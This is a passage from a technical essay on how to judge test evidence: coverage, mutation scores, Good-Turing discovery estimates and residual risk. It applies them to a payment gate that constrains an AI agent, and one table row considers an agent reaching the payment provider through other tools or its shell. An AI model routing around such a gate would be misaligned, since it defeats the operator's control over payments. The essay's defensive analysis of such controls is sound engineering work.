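The count also shows how many tests in a clean run are relevant to an invariant. If 500 of 10,000 clean tests fall into the category, the 3/N bound on the failure rate in that category is 0.6%, compared with 0.03% for the whole run.

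### Whether high coverage predicts fault detection

Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes tested this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They drew 31,000 test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. Larger suites covered more code and detected more mutants, but among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find untested code but is a poor target.

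*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) disputes this method. It argues that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed, because a tester who aims for higher coverage normally writes more tests, and a comparison at equal size removes that part of the benefit. Both results can be true, because the earlier one concerns what a coverage score adds once we know the size of a suite, while this one concerns what happens when a tester works towards a higher score.

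Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covers and how many bugs it finds. But the fuzzer with the highest coverage often didn't find the most bugs. The tests that Konstantinou and colleagues collected from AI models ran over 97% of the lines but missed most of the faults.

### Five million runs of one faulty line

The fault that Anthropic's model found in the video library FFmpeg is an extreme case. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the fault.

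Carlini and colleagues explain that the fault lies in how FFmpeg tracks slices, the parts into which the H.264 video format divides each frame. A table records which slice owns each small block of the picture. Its entries have 16 bits, and 65,535 means that no slice owns the position, but the slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. An attacker can therefore build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, so that the last is number 65,535. When FFmpeg checks whether a block in that slice at the edge of the picture has a neighbour in the same slice, the two numbers match. FFmpeg then treats the nonexistent neighbour as real, writes outside its memory and crashes.

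Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame. The comparison is true inside a slice and false at its border, so a few normal frames give full branch coverage. Condition coverage probably would not have required the number that triggers the crash either. Line coverage was complete after the first of the five million runs. Even if all the runs had been independent, the 3/N bound on the crash rate would apply only to files like the ones the tools generated, and an attacker can choose a different kind of file.

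The mismatch goes back to 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because it would be hard to turn into a working attack. If testers had recorded slice numbers near the table's limit as a separate category, they would have seen that no test fell into it.

FFmpeg also has the simpler problem of code that tests never reach. *Dissecting Software Graphs* (2026) divided one FFmpeg program into 198 regions and fuzzed it through several entry points, but 84% of the regions remained completely uncovered.

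### Mutation score

The mutation score measures whether tests detect faults, not just whether they run the code. It is the number of mutants that make at least one test fail, divided by the number of mutants that aren't equivalent. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can detect it.

*Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that surviving mutants are the best available indication of the faults that remain. Suppose the gate contains fault B, and one mutant corrects the wrong table entry. A test that distinguishes the two versions must fail on one of them. If it fails on the original, it reveals the fault. If it fails on the corrected version, it requires the wrong behaviour, and a competent tester wouldn't have written it. So that mutant survives as long as fault B is undetected. More survivors therefore suggest more undetected faults, but they don't show how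 many, and the tester still has to separate the important survivors from the equivalent mutants.

The argument holds only for faults that resemble mutants. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in Java programs and found that 73% were coupled to common kinds of mutant, meaning that tests which exposed the fault also detected additional mutants. The usual mutation tools make small changes to existing lines, so they would not produce fault C or D.

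Shaw used mutants to evaluate the tests for the governance system Oathpost. Oathpost's decision point evaluates each call with two separately written policy engines, and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules the call breaks. Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and the helper code they share, and ran 1,539 test cases on each. Seven mutants either failed to load or crashed the test process. The table shows what happened to the other 343.

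| Mutated code | Mutants | The engines disagreed | Only a written expected result failed | Detected in other ways | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engine (Rego) | 173 | 121 | 0 | 7 | 45 |
| Second engine (Python) | 63 | 56 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Shared helpers | 107 | 51 | 5 | 13 | 38 |

Eighty-six mutants (25%) survived every case. Some were equivalent, and Shaw didn't remove them, so 75% is a lower limit on the mutation score. If half the survivors were equivalent, the score would be 257 out of 300, or 86%.

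Another 149 mutants changed the code at three of the four places where Oathpost intercepts calls, and 73 of them survived the smaller set of cases that comes with the system. Shaw read the code around each survivor and traced many to redundant fields or to code that the tests couldn't reach. But some revealed real gaps that the operator could not have identified from the 49% survival rate alone. For example, the tests still passed when a mutant deleted the field that records on whose authority an agent makes a call.

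### Estimating the chance of something new

All these measures describe what the tests have already done. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test shows behaviour not seen before. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the usual estimate of it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this estimate to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how much of a rain forest's insect life a survey has missed.

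The estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once. Suppose 1,000 independent tests of the gate each attempt one release:

| Behaviour | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Refused because the amount was too large | 612 |
| Refused because nobody had approved it | 301 |
| Paid | 78 |
| Refused because of a halt | 6 |
| Refused because of a cancelled approval | 2 |
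| Refused because the gate had already paid it | 1 |

One behaviour appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next test shows something new is 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

To see why this works, set one test aside and ask whether the other 999 already showed its behaviour. The answer is no only if that behaviour appeared exactly once, which is true of f₁ of the n tests. More formally, let each test show behaviour i with probability pᵢ. After n tests, behaviour i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected discovery probability is

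U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Behaviour i appears exactly once in n tests with probability n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

E[f₁/n] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ = U(n − 1)

On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for a run with one test fewer, and slightly too high for the run itself.

Böhme relates the discovery probability to faults by counting failure as a separate behaviour. If no test has failed, failure is one of the unseen behaviours, so the chance that the next test fails can't exceed the discovery probability. This holds only if the tests are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the check recognises every violation. Even then, f₁/n is an estimate with random error, not a 95% bound. This estimate is zero if every observed behaviour has appeared at least twice, but after 1,000 tests without a failure, the 3/N bound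 still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a behaviour. If the tester records only "paid" and "refused", both soon appear many times and the estimate drops to zero. If it counts each distinct list of commands as a separate behaviour, nearly all appear only once and the estimate stays close to 100%.

For independent tests, the 3/N upper bound on the failure rate is usually tighter than the bound from the discovery probability, because most runs contain more than three behaviours seen only once. The discovery probability is still useful as a warning. If 10,000 tests pass but 2,000 behaviours appear only once, about one in five further tests would show a new behaviour, so the tester has good reason to continue.

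### Corrections to the estimate

In most programs, a single test exercises many pieces of code, which can make the estimate far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth test is the first to enter a part of the program with very long paths:

| Tests so far | Pieces of code seen once | Tests containing such a piece | Good-Turing estimate | Corrected estimate |
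|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

The ordinary formula can give a value such as 10.21, which can't be a probability, because it estimates how many new pieces of code the next test will reach rather than the chance that it will reach any. A correction by the statisticians Ma and Chao counts tests instead of pieces of code. They were inspired by the structure of Chinese poems, where several rare characters can appear in one line.

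Lee and Böhme, who presented the work in April 2026, compared the two estimates on eight real programs, using a fuzzer with coverage feedback switched off. The correction reduced the typical error to about a fifth. A tester who wanted to stop fuzzing the database SQLite at a discovery probability of 1 in 1,000 should have stopped after 6 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, and the ordinary one after almost 6 hours.

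Most new behaviour is harmless, so the discovery probability can be far higher than the actual risk. In four programs with bugs that such a fuzzer can find, the ordinary estimate was roughly 125 to 3,600 times the chance of finding a new bug, and the corrected estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times that chance.

Coverage feedback can lead testers to underestimate the remaining risk. When a fuzzer tries random lists of commands, each test has at most a 1 in 930,000 chance of finding fault A. Once the fuzzer has kept a list that pays a request whose amount has one correct byte, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, so an estimate based on the earlier tests no longer applies. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for independent tests substantially understate the risk, although Böhme's first experiments with the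 fuzzer AFL had suggested that the bias from this adaptation did little harm. A tester who relied on such estimates might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

One remedy is to count only the tests since the fuzzer last added an input to its corpus. In Lee and Böhme's experiments, this estimate was at least 100 times too low for every program. Another is to estimate the discovery probability separately for each input in the corpus, then average the results according to how often the fuzzer picks each input. With Lee and Böhme's correction, this estimate was typically about 33 times too high, which is crude but errs on the safe side. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test whether the bias becomes negligible once the number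 of pieces of code that have appeared exactly once equals the number that have appeared exactly twice.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, October 2026) presents the most recent correction, which moves the estimate slightly towards 50% when the sample is small and rare observations dominate. In the paper's example, an AI model answered a question 15 times with six different meanings, three of which appeared once. The correction raised the estimate from 20% to 20.4%, and the true value was 21%. With the paper's settings, an estimate of 0.1% would rise to 0.12% at most, so the correction matters little for long test runs. It also assumes independent draws, so it doesn't address adaptive bias.

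### What a low discovery probability leaves open

Hamlet and Taylor, whom Böhme cites, objected that however much fuzzing is done without finding a vulnerability, nobody can report with any confidence that none exists. Böhme replies that rare behaviours already seen carry information about those still unseen. The derivation above confirms this for the total probability of the unseen behaviours, but that doesn't answer the objection, which is about whether any vulnerability exists. A correct gate and one with the unguessable 128-bit condition described earlier produce the same records under the same tests, and therefore the same estimate, although the second can violate a safety invariant.

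Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, goes further, arguing that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, by which no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Spring therefore recommends investing in fast repairs and in systems that can withstand attacks. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, and a gate with six commands is small enough for such a proof. Spring's conclusion applies much better to the software around the gate, such as the operating system and the agent's other tools.

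### Evidence for the payment gate

No single score covers all the ways the gate could fail, so each invariant and each kind of failure needs evidence suited to it.

| What could fail | Result that would count | Result that wouldn't | Repeat after a change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant 1: special amounts (fault A) | Correct responses to every amount from 0 to 65,535 at every possible total | Full line coverage, or clean tests with amounts up to 400 | Amounts, number types, libraries or the compiler |
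| Invariant 1: payments at the same time | Clean runs under controlled schedules, with two payments that together exceed the limit | Any number of tests that send one command at a time | Threads, locks or the runtime |
| Invariant 1: retries | Clean runs with crashes and lost replies, checked against the provider's record | Clean runs with a fake provider that ignores repeated payments | Retries, storage or the provider's interface |
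| Invariant 2: halt during a release (fault C) | 6,000 clean runs with random priorities, each with a halt during a valid release | A proof that treats check and send as one step | Threads, locks or the runtime |
| Invariant 3: order of commands (fault B) | A complete model check that includes the last two commands, and every three-command sequence on the real gate | Full branch coverage, or a proof about a model that nobody compared with the code | The status table or the set of commands |
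| All three: another route (fault D) | Failed attempts to pay with every other tool and from the agent's shell | Any test of the gate alone | Tools, keys or network rules |
| All three: a hidden condition | A proof about the deployed code, or a known reason for every comparison in it | A discovery probability close to zero | Any code, with a reviewer other than its author |

The check in the first row is feasible because 1,001 possible totals and 65,536 amounts make only 65.6 million cases, which take just under two hours at 10,000 a second. With 32-bit amounts, the same check would take over 13 years, and only a proof could cover every case. The figure of 6,000 runs for fault C is based on two threads and 1,000 steps, as earlier.

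All these results apply only to the version that the tester examined, so the record should identify the exact build, the generator and the settings. The three-command sequences take a tenth of a second and the schedules about a minute, so a tester can repeat both after every change and run the full check of amounts overnight. Large projects have to choose which changes to test further. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses features such as how much of a change the fuzzer covered to predict which days' changes need extra fuzzing. In a simulation with data from 15 projects and 968 vulnerability reports, its best strategy needed about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability found. The gate's operator should still rerun everything, because a day that such a model classifies as harmless can include a change to the status table.

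### Combining evidence with shared blind spots

The chances that different methods miss a fault can be multiplied only if the methods miss faults independently. In that case, two methods that each miss 10% of faults together miss only 1%. But if neither can detect the same 8% of faults, such as those that depend on timing, together they miss about 8%. Adding a third method that also cannot detect these faults leaves that figure almost unchanged, though multiplication would give 0.1%. If the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the gate has a fault, clean results from all three methods lower it to 7.4%, not 0.1%.

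Mutants can show how much the blind spots overlap. Shaw's shipped cases detected 243 engine mutants. Adding 1,360 generated cases raised this to 249, so the larger set had almost the same blind spots for engine faults. The generated cases did, however, find the skipped policy check that the shipped cases had missed. In the shared helper code, 36% of mutants survived, compared with 5% in the Python engine, because a fault in a helper changes both engines' answers in the same way. Agreement between the engines is therefore weak evidence that the code they share is correct.

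The overlap between two methods' findings also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones they catch again. In the main comparison by Shukla and colleagues, one testing agent found 126 bugs, the other found 113, and 70 were the same. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about 126 × 113 / 70, or 203. Together they found 169, which leaves about 34 that neither found. But bugs that are easy for one agent to find are probably easy for the other too. If so, the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and the estimate of 34 is too low.

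Evidence is easier to combine when each piece supports a different step of one argument. The gate keeps its invariants if the proof is right about the model, the running code matches the model, and every payment passes through the gate. If these steps have at most a 1%, 2% and 3% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 6%, whether or not the failures are related. The three figures would be judgments rather than measurements, but they can help identify where more work would be useful. Checking the proof a second time could lower the 6% bound by at most one percentage point, while closing every other route to the provider could lower it by three.
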